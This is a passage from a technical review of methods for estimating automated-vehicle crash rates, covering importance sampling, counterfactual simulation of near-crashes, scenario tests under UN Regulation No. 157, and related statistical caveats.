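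If two simulations of the same traffic agree, that validates the sampling but not the driver model. The researchers checked that simulated speeds and gaps closely matched the recordings over 20,000 kilometres, but that is evidence about everyday driving. Neither tested car had a crash or close cut-in during 2,000 kilometres of ordinary simulation.

### Learning how often to interfere

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) replaced the fixed share of altered draws with a neural network. Criticality still determines which car moves dangerously and how, and the network sets the probability of that move, from 0.1% to 99.9%.

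This choice matters most on long trips. A 25-kilometre drive at 30 metres per second contains roughly 20 critical moments, based on the share of time steps the researchers classed as critical. A trip with no dangerous moves would have a weight of about a million if the chance of such a move were 50% at each critical moment, but only about 1.2 if the chance were 1%.

The network's training penalises it for each crash, and the penalty grows with the crash's weight. Heavily weighted crashes make the estimate vary from one evaluation to the next, so minimising the penalty also minimises the variance. But most training data contain no crash and no moment that could have led to one. In a simpler trial, where the network only had to cause crashes, it learned nothing from the full data. It succeeded once the researchers discarded the 99.3% of time steps that were not critical and linked the rest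 together, which is what "dense" in the paper's title refers to.

The reward penalizes only crashes that occur, so a network that trains on traffic it controls can improve its score by avoiding heavily weighted crashes instead of making them more common. Earlier searches missed failures by accident, but this training rewards the network for avoiding them. When Feng and colleagues trained a network this way, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. They avoided the problem by collecting the training data under a fixed rule that gave the dangerous move a 1% chance at each critical moment.

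The trained network needed 91,000 tests where ordinary simulation needed 190 million, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. The speed-up ranged from 940 to 2,300 times across highway trips of 400 metres to 25 kilometres, and was 2,370 times at a simulated German roundabout. The weighted results again matched ordinary simulation, this time on crash type, impact speed and the closeness of near misses.

The benchmark is less precise than its size suggests. At a crash rate of 1.58 per 10 million tests, the 234 million ordinary tests contain only about 37 crashes. That is enough to detect an estimate that misses half the risk, but not one that misses a tenth. As in the earlier studies, Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean only unbiased relative to the simulated traffic. They then treat results in that traffic as representing real-world safety because they built the simulation from recorded driving.

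### A real car among virtual ones

The 2023 experiments included a physical car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware. It drove on a highway track and an urban track in Michigan with no other cars around it. A computer simulated the traffic and sent the virtual cars' positions to the Lincoln by radio. The Lincoln sent back its own position so that the virtual cars could respond.

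The crash-rate estimates settled to within 30% after 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one. Ordinary testing would have taken more than 20 million tests on each track, so the accelerated method was over 100,000 times faster. This speed-up is not comparable with the 2,100 from simulation, because the researchers switched to simpler simulated drivers for the track tests. With the original driver model, even the accelerated method would have needed around 10,000 laps, too many for a university group.

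The track tests add real steering, braking and communication delays to the evaluation. They don't test the car's ability to see, because it received the other vehicles' positions directly. The physical estimate also has no benchmark, because nobody drove the 20 million ordinary laps. The narrow interval after 117 tests shows that the estimate had stabilized, but it could still be wrong.

### Objections from the reviewers

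One peer reviewer of the 2021 paper suspected that its comparison of driving tests with human intelligence tests was a category error. The authors removed the comparison but kept the phrase "driving intelligence", which they measure by the crash rate. The objection was fair, but it concerns the name of the result and doesn't change what the crash rate means.

Another reviewer asked for evidence that the method detects the kinds of crashes that happen on real roads. The authors responded with the comparison of five crash types, which shows that two simulations agree. A third reviewer pointed out that simulated environments tend to differ from real ones and that no real-world experiment supported the claim of unbiasedness. The authors acknowledged that all their experiments were simulations and left track testing to later work. The 2023 track tests only partly addressed this concern because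 their traffic was still simulated.

### What the stand-in cannot foresee

The method raises the frequency of only those crashes that the stand-in predicts. Suppose the neural-network car of 2021 had another fault, such as misjudging a gentle bend, that doubled its crash rate and that the stand-in lacked. The resulting crashes would be no more common in the test than in ordinary traffic. The chance of seeing even one in 23,200 tests is about 0.4%, so almost every evaluation would estimate the crash rate at half its true value. If one did occur, it would have a weight of about 1 and would raise the estimate to more than 250 times the rate of the predicted crashes.

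A poor stand-in makes the estimate less accurate for an evaluator who stops after 23,200 tests. The 2021 paper treats it only as a loss of efficiency, which is correct in principle because the estimate stays unbiased. The paper suggests improving the stand-in with test results from earlier versions of the same car, which would help with known faults but not new ones. The long ordinary simulations are better protection, and they revealed no large hidden fault in either tested car, but the method is meant to replace them.

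Faults of this kind may be common. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, cite a 2024 analysis by Abdel-Aty and Ding in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

### Behaviour the recordings barely contain

The 2021 driver model gives zero probability to any move that never appears in the recordings. The move's criticality is then also zero, so it never occurs in the test, however dangerous it would be. By the $3/n$ bound, a manoeuvre absent from the 14,000 recorded lane changes could still occur as often as once in 4,700 lane changes. The list of moves also limits background cars' braking to 4 metres per second squared, about half of what a real car can manage in an emergency stop on a dry road. Both simulations leave out unrecorded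 moves and harder braking, so their agreement provides no evidence about either.

Collecting more data from everyday driving adds examples of the missing behaviour only slowly, because that behaviour is rare. Crash records contain it, but *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is hard to train a driver model on them. The records are few, cover some kinds of crash much better than others, and come as written reports, videos and reconstructions, only a fraction of which contain complete trajectories.

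Liu and colleagues, several of whom also co-wrote the earlier papers, instead gave each simulated driver a small probability of temporarily failing to notice other vehicles, signs or traffic lights. They adjusted these probabilities until the simulated crashes resembled five years of Michigan crash records. The simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in the records, with a similar mix of crash types and locations. Since they tuned the model to these records, the match shows that the tuning worked. Predicting crashes in a city whose records they had not used would be a much stronger test.

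### Scenario tests plus a crash rate

Liu and colleagues propose that independent testers put automated vehicles through two evaluations. One of them, the "Driver Licensing Test", consists of set scenarios, such as a cut-in or a pedestrian crossing the road, at several levels of difficulty. The level depends on how hard the car must brake to avoid a collision, compared with how hard human drivers brake in recorded encounters. The test excludes cases where no driver could avoid a collision. A car fails a scenario if it collides in even one case, and it fails the whole test if it fails one scenario.

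Passing such a test doesn't establish a crash rate or show whether the car gets itself into danger, for instance by lingering in another driver's blind spot. The "Driving Intelligence Test" therefore places the car in simulated city traffic where other vehicles occasionally make adversarial moves, and weights the results to estimate crashes per mile.

In simulation, a recent version of Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. It stopped for pedestrians at a crosswalk in all 50 cases but hit pedestrians crossing elsewhere in 26 of 33 cases. In one collision, the pedestrian was almost 15 metres away at the start, and the car braked late and weakly. These results show faults directly and don't need weighting.

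The second evaluation ran for about 3,500 laps and gave 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, around 1,000 times the human rate. The comparison is rough for two reasons, though neither comes close to explaining a thousandfold gap. The simulation counts contacts below 5 miles per hour, while the human rate comes from police crash reports, which miss many minor collisions. The researchers also excluded laps in which the car got stuck, although getting stuck in a roundabout was one of the faults they found.

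The elaborate sampling is hardly necessary for a car this unsafe. Ordinary simulation would produce about 30 crashes in 10,000 miles, so checking the weighted figure would take little computation. The method is needed for cars that crash about as rarely as people do, and for those cars the errors in the driver model and the stand-in matter far more.

Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla Model 3 running the company's Full Self-Driving software on a track, using a dummy car and a dummy child. The Tesla passed all ten cases across two scenarios. Liu and colleagues don't compare either system's results with its crashes on public roads. Tesla's software does drive on public roads, but ten passed cases don't provide a rate to check against its record there.

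### Scenarios built from real crashes

Peng and colleagues designed CrashSim to make the dangerous driver behave more like a real one. In real crashes, the other driver often notices the danger and brakes before impact. In scenarios from two earlier generators, the other car mostly kept accelerating towards the tested one.

CrashSim starts with a recorded city scene and uses an AI model to pick a nearby car that could plausibly cause a conflict. It searches a library of reconstructed crashes and near misses for a similar case, then uses its movements and timing to guide a traffic generator trained on ordinary driving. A small number of real crashes can therefore shape many new scenarios, and the researchers produced over 4,000.

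The emergency response took up 22% of the simulated crash sequences and 32% of real ones. Without the library, the simulated share fell to 12%. The mix of crash types was also close to national statistics, and would match them if about 9% of the simulated crashes were moved to other categories.

Even with this realism, the scenarios are not a sample of real traffic. CrashSim steers its generator towards collisions and keeps the candidates that best meet its objectives. It does not calculate how often each scenario would arise on the road, so it provides no importance weights and no estimate of deployed risk. The national mix of crash types also reflects human drivers' mistakes, and an automated car with different weaknesses would have a different mix.

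Peng and colleagues used the scenarios to compare five planners, the parts of a driving system that choose the car's path. On a normalised scale, the gap between the best and worst planner grew from 0.08 in ordinary scenes to 0.58 in the crash scenarios. The wider gap makes weaknesses easier to see, but the ranking might not hold on the road, where dangerous encounters are only part of the risk. Peng and colleagues did not compare the ranking with any planner's crashes in real traffic.

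## Crashes produced by weakening other drivers' responses

CrashSim and the Michigan simulators create danger by changing another driver's initial action. A different method keeps a recorded conflict and changes only how another driver responds to it. The evaluator takes a near-crash, a conflict in which only rapid braking or swerving prevented a crash, and simulates what would have happened if that driver had responded late, weakly, or not at all, as if asleep. This is a form of counterfactual simulation, which replays a recorded event with one thing altered.

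Evaluators like this method because near-crashes are much more common than crashes. SHRP2, the largest study of everyday driving, put sensors in the cars of 3,247 American volunteers, who drove almost 80 million kilometres. Olleja, Bärgman and Lübbe (2022) point out in *Can non-crash naturalistic driving data be an alternative to crash data* that all this driving produced only 125 rear-end crashes. Deleting the drivers' responses from a few hundred near-crashes can produce as many simulated crashes.

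### The one factor that simulation supplies

Suppose that conflict $i$ occurs $f_i$ times per million miles, that the driver who needs to respond fails to do so with probability $p_i$, and that the conflict then ends in a crash with probability $c_i$. The implied crash rate per million miles is

$$R = \sum_i f_i\,p_i\,c_i.$$

Deleting the other driver's response in simulation gives only $c_i$. The frequency $f_i$ has to come from records of real driving, and $p_i$ from evidence about how often drivers fail to respond in that kind of conflict. As in importance sampling, each simulated crash should be weighted by $p_i$, because non-response is certain in the simulation but has probability $p_i$ on the road.

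Suppose 500 of 1,000 near-crashes would become crashes if the other driver didn't respond. If drivers fail to respond 1% of the time, regardless of the conflict, we should expect 5 crashes. If they fail more often in the 500 dangerous conflicts, at 3%, we should expect 15. The simulation produces 500 crashes in both cases because it removes the response.

Measuring the average failure rate helps less than one might hope. For $N$ equally common conflicts, the expected number of crashes is

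$$N\left(\bar p\,\bar c + \operatorname{cov}(p,c)\right),$$

where the bars denote averages and the covariance measures whether drivers fail more often in the conflicts that most need a response. In the second case the average failure rate is 2%. An evaluator who measured it perfectly and multiplied it by the 50% of conflicts that are dangerous would predict 10 crashes. The covariance accounts for the other 5.

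Some researchers assume a value for $p$. *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (2018) describes simulated traffic in which every driver makes one error per second. The resulting crash count is useful for comparing two road layouts, as long as drivers are equally likely to make each error on both, but not as a forecast.

### Why inattention and danger are linked

The same lapse often causes both the conflict and the failure to respond to it. A driver reading a phone doesn't notice the shrinking gap to the car ahead or its brake lights. Fog and glare also let a conflict develop further and delay the response.

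Failure can also become less likely as a conflict becomes more dangerous. Olleja (2026), in *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, analysed recordings from cars that tracked where their drivers were looking. Drivers looked away from the road far less often when they were closing in on the car ahead, and their longest glances away became rarer. They adjusted much less to a short gap that wasn't shrinking. At a gap of 0.7 seconds, their adjustment cut the estimated crash risk by about 25%, which left it far above the risk at longer gaps. Even the sign of the covariance is therefore hard to guess.

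Another problem with starting from near-crashes is that somebody responded in every one of them. For example, a set of 1,000 conflicts might include 990 in which the driver is awake and fails to respond 1% of the time, and 10 in which the driver is asleep. If every conflict without a response ends in a crash, the first group produces about 10 crashes and 980 near-crashes, and the second produces 10 crashes and no near-crashes. An evaluator who has only the near-crashes and knows the 1% figure will predict about 10 crashes when about 20 occur. Simulating each near-crash more accurately won't fix this, because none of the near-crashes involves a sleeping driver.

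A mismatch of this kind appears in real data from the 100-car study, an earlier American project. Jonasson and Rootzén analyzed the data with extreme value statistics, which model the tail of a distribution, and found a severe discrepancy between near-crashes and crashes in which the instrumented car struck the one ahead. They thought the study's rear-striking crashes, rather than its near-crashes, had little relevance for improving safety.

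### Generated crashes beside real ones

Olleja and colleagues checked whether generated crashes resemble real ones. They made one set of crashes from SHRP2 near-crashes in which a driver had braked to avoid the car ahead. They held the following car at constant speed from the moment the lead car began to brake until the two collided. After they dropped cases with missing data, repeated braking or no resulting crash, 131 crashes remained.

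They made a second set from drone footage of ordinary driving on German highways. They picked moments when a lead car braked at 2 metres per second squared or more while another car followed within five seconds, and generated 378 crashes from these moments in the same way. For comparison, they used reconstructions of 134 real rear-end crashes on German highways.

Olleja and colleagues found substantially lower impact speeds in both sets of generated crashes than in real ones, even though a driver who never brakes is close to the worst case.

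The physics of following another car explains much of this. Suppose two cars travel at the same speed with a gap $d$ between them, and the lead car brakes steadily at rate $a$. If the follower doesn't slow down, it hits the lead car at a closing speed of $\sqrt{2ad}$, provided the lead car is still moving. With a gap of 20 metres and braking of 3 metres per second squared, that is 11 metres per second, or about 40 km/h. But a driver travelling at 108 km/h who fails to notice a stationary queue hits it at that speed. In more than half of the real crashes, the follower had caught up with a slow or stationary vehicle that had not braked. The generated crashes excluded this type because their selection rule required the lead car to brake.

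Olleja and colleagues then added two simulated automatic braking systems to all three sets. The basic system brakes when it calculates that braking any later would not prevent the crash. The second also waits until the driver could no longer comfortably steer around the obstacle, which reduces unnecessary braking.

| Source of the crashes | Crashes | Closing speed of 10 km/h or less at the start | Left with basic braking | Left with patient braking |
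|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real crashes | 134 | 13% | 22 (16%) | 34 (25%) |
| Near-crashes | 131 | 75% | 12 (9%) | 19.9 (15%) |
| Everyday driving | 378 | 89% | 11 (3%) | 41 (11%) |

(The 19.9 is an average over possible sideways positions of the cars, which SHRP2 did not record.)

The basic system fails to prevent 3% of the crashes generated from everyday driving but 16% of real crashes, a rate more than five times as high. For crashes generated from near-crashes the figure is 9%, which is closer to the real one, and with so few crashes the gap between 9% and 16% could be due to chance. The basic system prevents more crashes than the more patient one in all three sets, but the size of the difference varies. Patience raises the number of remaining crashes by about half in the real set and nearly quadruples it in the everyday set.

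The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The German database includes only crashes in which investigators suspected an injury, so it leaves out minor crashes. The SHRP2 near-crashes come from another country and mostly from slower roads. A fairer test would match the two sets on road type and speed.

Making the simulated drivers more realistic would make the generated crashes, which are already too mild, even milder. Olleja cites an earlier study by Bärgman and others in which simulated drivers looked away for realistic lengths of time, or braked less hard than they could have. The average change in speed at impact was about half of what unresponsive drivers produced. More severe crashes therefore have to come from the choice of conflicts to simulate. Olleja describes one method, developed by Wu in 2024, that combines recordings of everyday driving with crash records to generate crashes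 of every severity.

### Near-crashes per severe crash

A system's overall benefit depends on several types of conflict, and some types turn into severe crashes much more often than others. In *Challenges and Recommendations Using Surrogates for Safety Impact Assessment*, Bärgman, Zhao and Flannagan (2025) found about 16 near-crashes for every severe crash in the SHRP2 data when a car turned across another's path, and 115 when a car closed in on the one ahead. They call these ratios multipliers and recommend a separate one for each type of scenario.

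Suppose an evaluator has 160 turning near-crashes and 1,150 rear-end near-crashes, and a new system prevents 20% of the turning ones and 80% of the rear-end ones. The system prevents 952 of the 1,310 near-crashes, or 73%. But at the SHRP2 ratios, each group corresponds to 10 severe crashes, so the system prevents 2 severe turning crashes and 8 severe rear-end crashes, or half the total.

Simulation leaves out the product of $p$ and $c$, which the multiplier roughly estimates for that scenario as one severe crash per 16 near-crashes. Because this estimate comes from counting real events, it already includes any link between inattention and danger.

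However, it doesn't correct for differences within a scenario type. The calculation assumes that a system preventing 80% of rear-end near-crashes also prevents 80% of severe rear-end crashes. Bärgman and colleagues warn that this may often be false, and that a system could even reduce one while increasing the other. The automatic braking results are a reason to worry, because the remaining crashes were disproportionately those that looked least like near-crashes. The ratios also describe human drivers. An automated car doesn't fall asleep, but it may fail to recognise an overturned lorry, so nobody can infer its ratio of near-crashes to crashes from human data.

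### A range of human reactions

Instead of deleting the response, an evaluator can simulate many possible responses and weight each by how common it is. If $P_i(r)$ is the probability of response $r$ in conflict $i$, and $c_i(r)$ is the probability of a crash given that response, the crash rate becomes

$$R = \sum_i f_i \sum_r P_i(r)\,c_i(r).$$

In *Fractional Collisions*, Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues (2025) apply this at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company. They identify which road user started the conflict and the earliest moment the other could have noticed it. From that moment, they simulate a range of human reaction times and braking strengths, based on published studies and Nuro's own recordings. In one illustration, a cyclist rides out in front of a car. Half of the modelled drivers avoid a collision, 30% cause property damage and 20% cause an injury, so the conflict counts as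 half a collision.

They tested the method on 82 reconstructed SHRP2 scenes, 17 of which had ended in a crash. It predicted 17.15 crashes. Simulating the same scenes with drivers who never brake produced 34 crashes, about twice as many.

The agreement to within 1% is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose how many scenes of each kind to include. On average, the method assigned 0.74 of a crash to each scene that had ended in a crash and 0.07 to each near-crash. These errors are expected, because drivers who crashed tended to react more slowly than average and those who avoided a crash tended to react faster. The undercount from crashes and the overcount from near-crashes cancel only when the two kinds of scene are included in the right proportion. The SHRP2 records the scenes came from held 33 relevant crashes and 497 near-crashes. If the chosen scenes were typical of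 those, the same averages would predict about 59 crashes instead of 33.

A second set of scenes, from dashboard cameras, had the opposite imbalance, with 131 crashes and only 37 near-crashes. The method predicted 79 crashes. Roy-Singh and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to the mix of scenes and say an accurate total requires a representative share of near-crashes. In the SHRP2 test, the method predicted 14 crashes severe enough to injure someone, compared with the 10 that occurred.

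Modelling a range of drivers gives a fairer comparison between people and machines, though. Roy-Singh and colleagues put Nuro's software in the responder's place in 205 of the reconstructed scenes. It crashed in 26, while the original drivers had crashed in 103. But many of those scenes were in the collection because a human had crashed, so the original drivers were an unlucky or inattentive group. The modelled drivers would have crashed about 68 times, which reduces the software's advantage from a factor of four to 2.6. Any comparison with reconstructed crashes, including Waymo's published comparisons, has to account for this selection effect.

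### Traffic that cannot react

Evaluators can also unintentionally remove other drivers' responses. A cheap way to test new driving software is to replay recorded traffic around it. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths exactly and cannot react. If the software brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the vehicle behind can drive into it, creating a conflict that was not in the recorded traffic.

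*LitSim* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how collision rates change when background vehicles can react to avoid a crash. It replayed 25-second stretches of American traffic around a car that drove almost as the original had. In a version that could not predict and resolve conflicts, 10.3% of vehicles collided. When the full version predicted a collision, it took control of a background vehicle and made it brake or yield, which lowered the rate to 3.5%. It took over only 2.4% of the vehicles. Even 3.5% is far too high to be realistic for 25 seconds of driving, so most of the remaining collisions must also be artefacts. Three other common traffic models produced rates between 5.3% and 8.7%, so an evaluator's choice of traffic model could more than double the apparent danger.

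Nuro's engineers met the same problem when they replayed a quarter of a million miles of recordings. They found 376 conflicts that other road users had apparently started, about one every 665 miles. In some of these, the other vehicle seemed recklessly aggressive only because the simulated car was no longer where the recorded one had been. The engineers accept this inflated count when they search for faults, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed fault, but it is a serious error when estimating a crash rate.

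Letting the other vehicles react creates another difficulty, because a driver who stops responding affects everyone nearby. In *Implicit Multiagent Coordination at Unsignalized Intersections via Multimodal Inference*, Mavrogiannis, DeCastro and Srinivasa (2020) simulated two to four cars crossing a junction without lights or signs. In some runs, one car ignored the others and drove through at its preferred speed. The group then tended to finish sooner, because that car cleared the junction quickly and left more room.

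The inattentive car also affected how well the other cars' planning worked. With two or three cars at the junction, cars given information about where everyone was heading tended to collide more often than cars without it. Mavrogiannis and colleagues suspect that uncertainty made the cars without this information more cautious. The simulated cars could see everything and chose between only two speeds, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real junctions. But the experiment shows why an evaluator can't always remove one driver's response and leave everyone else's path unchanged. In a real near-crash, the driver ahead might see that the car behind isn't slowing down and move out of its way.

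Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, acknowledged this in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). The company had simulated what its cars would have done if safety drivers had not taken over. It noted that some simulated collisions might not have happened, because other people could have acted differently, and that some apparent escapes might have ended in collisions. It suggested assigning probabilities to a range of human responses, as Roy-Singh and colleagues later did.

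### Pilots who do not follow the alert

Aviation has a more developed way of handling the same problem. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. To estimate how much TCAS reduces the risk of collision, analysts use radar recordings to build an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft approach one another. They then simulate many encounters from this model, with and without TCAS. The simulations can include pilots who respond slowly, weakly or not at all, in proportions based on recordings of real alerts.

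These proportions can matter more than the design of the system. Suppose the system removes 95% of the collision risk when pilots follow its instructions and none when they don't. If 10% of pilots don't follow them, the remaining risk is $0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 100\% = 14.5\%$ of the original. Over two thirds of that comes from the pilots who don't follow the instructions. Perfecting the instructions would reduce the risk less than halving the number of those pilots.

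Non-response is easier to measure in the air than on the road. An alert has an exact time and a correct response, and the flight data show whether the pilot responded correctly. A driver gets no such signal, so researchers have to judge when the conflict became noticeable. Roy-Singh and colleagues warn that measured reaction times are very sensitive to this judgment.

Even a measured probability can be wrong for the most dangerous encounters. In 2002 an air traffic controller noticed late that two aircraft were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany, and told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend. TCAS issued the same crew an alert to climb. They followed the controller and hit a cargo aircraft that was descending in response to its own TCAS alert, and all 71 people on both aircraft died. The controller intervened because the situation was dangerous, and the intervention made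 the crew less likely to follow the alert. An average compliance rate from routine alerts would not capture that link between danger and compliance.

### How much a car relies on others

A simulation in which other drivers don't respond is a good way to measure how much a car's safety depends on other people making way for it. Imagine two automated cars that each cause one crash per million miles. The first starts ten conflicts over that distance, and other drivers resolve nine of them. The second starts one conflict, which nobody can avoid. In the simulation, the first car crashes ten times and the second once. If drivers in real traffic became twice as likely to fail to resolve a conflict, perhaps on a wet night, the first car's crash rate would double and the second's would stay the same.

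For this comparison, an evaluator needs a fair count of the conflicts each car starts but doesn't need to know how often drivers fail to respond. If the evaluator uses replayed traffic, getting a fair count means first removing the conflicts that the replay itself created.

In Nuro's replay of a quarter of a million miles, the company's software started six conflicts with other vehicles that carried some risk of a collision. Roy-Singh and colleagues estimated that, after allowing for human reactions, these would have led to 2.1 collisions, 0.4 of which would have caused an injury. In one conflict, the car began a right turn into a gap and then stopped for no reason in the lane it had entered. The model predicts that 91.5% of drivers would avoid hitting the car and that the rest would hit it and cause an injury. The exact percentage depends on the assumed reaction times, and the replay may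 have inflated the risk, but the car should not have stopped there in any case.

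## Scenario tests for vehicle approval under UN Regulation No. 157

Before a car goes on sale, an approval authority has to decide from evidence of this kind whether to approve it. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out how to do this for automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorways without driver input. The regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h when it took effect in January 2021, and has allowed up to 130 km/h since January 2023.

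The regulation forbids the system to cause "any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The hard part is deciding which collisions those are.

### Cut-ins, cut-outs and sudden braking

The regulation describes three situations in which another driver creates the danger: a cut-in, sudden braking by the car ahead, and a cut-out, in which the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle. A few numbers define each case, mainly the speeds of the vehicles, the gaps between them, how fast a car moves sideways and how hard it brakes.

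For some combinations the regulation itself draws the line. The system must not hit a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that car has just cut in and shortened the gap. It must also avoid a slower car that cuts in at a steady speed, after at least 0.72 seconds of visible sideways movement, if the time to collision in seconds is more than

$$\frac{v}{2 \times 6} + 0.35.$$

Here $v$ is the closing speed in metres per second, and the time to collision is its value when the other car's front tyre is 30 centimetres over the lane marking. The first term corresponds to the distance a car needs to lose the closing speed by braking at 6 metres per second squared. The second allows about a third of a second of delay. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres, so the rule covers a cut-in 12 metres ahead but not one 11 metres ahead.

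### Two simulated careful drivers

Authorities can use two driver simulations as guidance for combinations that these rules don't settle. Each is meant to represent a "competent and careful" human driver, and a crash counts as preventable if the simulated driver avoids it.

One of them, which could be called the fixed-delay driver, ignores a car in the next lane until the car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. It brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds, and then brakes hard, at about 7.6 metres per second squared.

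The other, an anticipating driver, predicts whether the two cars are on a collision course and brakes in proportion to the danger. It brakes at up to 4 metres per second squared as a precaution and at up to 6 when a crash is imminent.

These models also define how difficult a test is. For the fixed-delay driver, a cut-in is "difficult" if avoiding a collision takes braking of 5 metres per second squared or more, and "unavoidable" if even 7.6 is too little. Authorities must include both kinds of case where they exist. In an unavoidable case the car may crash, but it must not switch off or unreasonably change how it drives. Sudden braking by the car ahead produces no difficult or unavoidable cases for the fixed-delay driver, because that driver keeps a two-second gap and can stop in time.

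### What a pass establishes

The approval authority chooses the speeds and gaps for the track tests. The regulation's requirements apply to every combination within the system's operating range, but a pass is direct evidence only about the combinations tested. It is indirect evidence about similar combinations if the car's behaviour changes smoothly between them, which is not guaranteed for software. It does not provide a crash rate, because the tests don't reflect how often each combination occurs on the road.

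The car must also drive on public roads, for about 16 hours if the test covers both free-flowing and congested traffic. By the $3/n$ bound, 16 hours without a crash rule out only crash rates above roughly one every five hours. A car that crashed once every 50 hours would still have about a 73% chance of finishing the test without a crash. The road test is useful for checking ordinary conduct, such as obeying speed limits and avoiding needless braking.

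The regulation requires the manufacturer to show that the deployed system will not increase overall risk compared with manual driving, and to show the same for each safety-relevant scenario. But the manufacturer chooses the method of analysis, the authority checks selected parts of it, and the prescribed tests can't supply the missing rate.

### The reference drivers in real near-crashes

A test against a simulated careful driver is only as good as the simulation. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both reference drivers in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, using 38 real near-crash cut-ins from the SHRP2 recordings. They removed the human driver's braking, as in the simulations of unresponsive drivers described earlier, and let each reference driver respond instead. With no response, 24 of the 38 cut-ins ended in a crash.

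| | Fixed-delay driver | Anticipating driver |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Compared with the human driver | Later in 79% | Earlier in 74% |
| Median difference | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The fixed-delay driver therefore crashed in 3 of the 24 cut-ins that needed a response, although the real drivers had avoided a crash in all 24. With so few events, the underlying crash rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. The crashes are easy to explain, because the delay lasts 1.15 seconds however fast the other car is moving sideways. If a car 1.8 metres wide drifts from the middle of a 3.5-metre lane at 0.5 metres per second, it is 10 centimetres over the line when the fixed-delay driver brakes. At 1.5 metres per second, it is 1.25 metres over. In all three crashes, the other car was moving sideways relatively fast.

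The real drivers were probably not especially careful. Two thirds were under 35, and SHRP2 mostly flagged events by hard braking or swerving, which leaves out drivers who saw the cut-in coming and eased off the accelerator. A careful driver should have responded earlier than this group, so the comparison understates how late the fixed-delay driver is relative to a careful one.

The same reasoning weakens Olleja and colleagues' claim that the anticipating driver is overly careful, since a median lead of 0.7 seconds might be about right. Their stronger evidence is that it once braked for a car two lanes away. They also cite an earlier study of everyday motorway driving, in which it often reacted to cars that never left their lanes.

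### How a wrong reference driver moves the pass mark

Suppose a careful driver would crash in 10 of 1,000 cut-ins, and a late-braking reference driver would crash in 40, including those 10. The approval process then treats all 40 as unpreventable. An automated car can crash in 30 of those 40 and still pass, even though that is three times as many crashes as the careful driver would have.

A reference driver that brakes too early has the opposite effect. If it crashes in only 2 of the 1,000 cut-ins, a car that performs exactly like the careful person fails in 8. Olleja and colleagues describe how this could happen. Another car wobbles slightly in its lane, and the reference driver slows down. When the other car swerves across two seconds later, the reference driver has already made room, but a careful human would have had no reason to slow down. A developer could meet such a standard by building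 a car that brakes at every wobble, which would bother the drivers behind and might endanger them.

The regulation accepts guidance from either reference driver, so the pass mark can depend on which one the authority consults. Olleja and colleagues want reference drivers tested against both near-crashes and crashes, and on when they brake as well as whether they crash. Traffic data are needed to judge how much a misplaced pass mark matters on the road, because that depends on how common the disputed cut-ins are.

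### From scenarios to crashes per hour

Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, have developed a way to combine the two. As de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, explain, the risk from one kind of scenario is its frequency multiplied by the probability that it ends in a crash. If recordings lasting $T$ hours contain $N$ cut-ins, the estimated number of crashes per hour is

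$$\frac{N}{T} \times \hat\mu,$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the crash probability estimated by importance sampling. To obtain the base distribution $p$, the researchers placed a small bell curve on each recorded cut-in and averaged the curves, so they didn't have to assume an overall shape. They then ran 10,000 plain simulations, picked the 200 with the shortest times to collision, and built the proposal distribution $q$ around those in the same way. Another 10,000 simulations drawn from $q$ gave the crash probability.

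The recordings came from 20 people driving a set route, for 63 hours in total. The system under test was a simple adaptive cruise control that could brake at no more than 6 metres per second squared, with no human to intervene:

| Scenario | Times per hour | Crash probability | Crashes per hour | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | 20.6 | 0.0073 | 0.151 | 0.033 |
| Cut-in | 4.7 | 0.0019 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
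| Slower car ahead | 4.6 | 0.0092 | 0.043 | 0.024 |

Together these come to about one crash every five hours, which would be unacceptable in a real product. De Gelder and Op den Camp chose the controller to demonstrate the method, and they don't compare its estimated crash rate with any real crash record. Drivers who use cruise control normally do intervene.

The table also shows why a list of pass marks is a poor guide to risk. Braking by the car ahead is less likely to end in a crash than an approach to a slower car, but it causes over three times as many crashes because it happens much more often.

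### Where the uncertainty comes from

The standard errors in the table combine three sources of uncertainty. Write $r$ for the frequency of a scenario and $\mu$ for its crash probability. The variance of the estimated risk is approximately

$$r^2\sigma_\mu^2 + \mu^2\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_r^2\sigma_\mu^2, \qquad \sigma_\mu^2 = \sigma_{\text{data}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{sim}}^2.$$

The term $\sigma_r$ reflects how much the number of scenarios varies from hour to hour, $\sigma_{\text{sim}}$ reflects the limited number of simulations, and $\sigma_{\text{data}}$ reflects how few real scenarios the base distribution was fitted to. To measure $\sigma_{\text{data}}$, the researchers drew 297 cut-ins at random from the 297 recorded ones, allowing repeats, then refitted $p$ and reweighted the existing simulations with the new $p$. They repeated these steps 1,000 times to see how much the crash probability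 varied.

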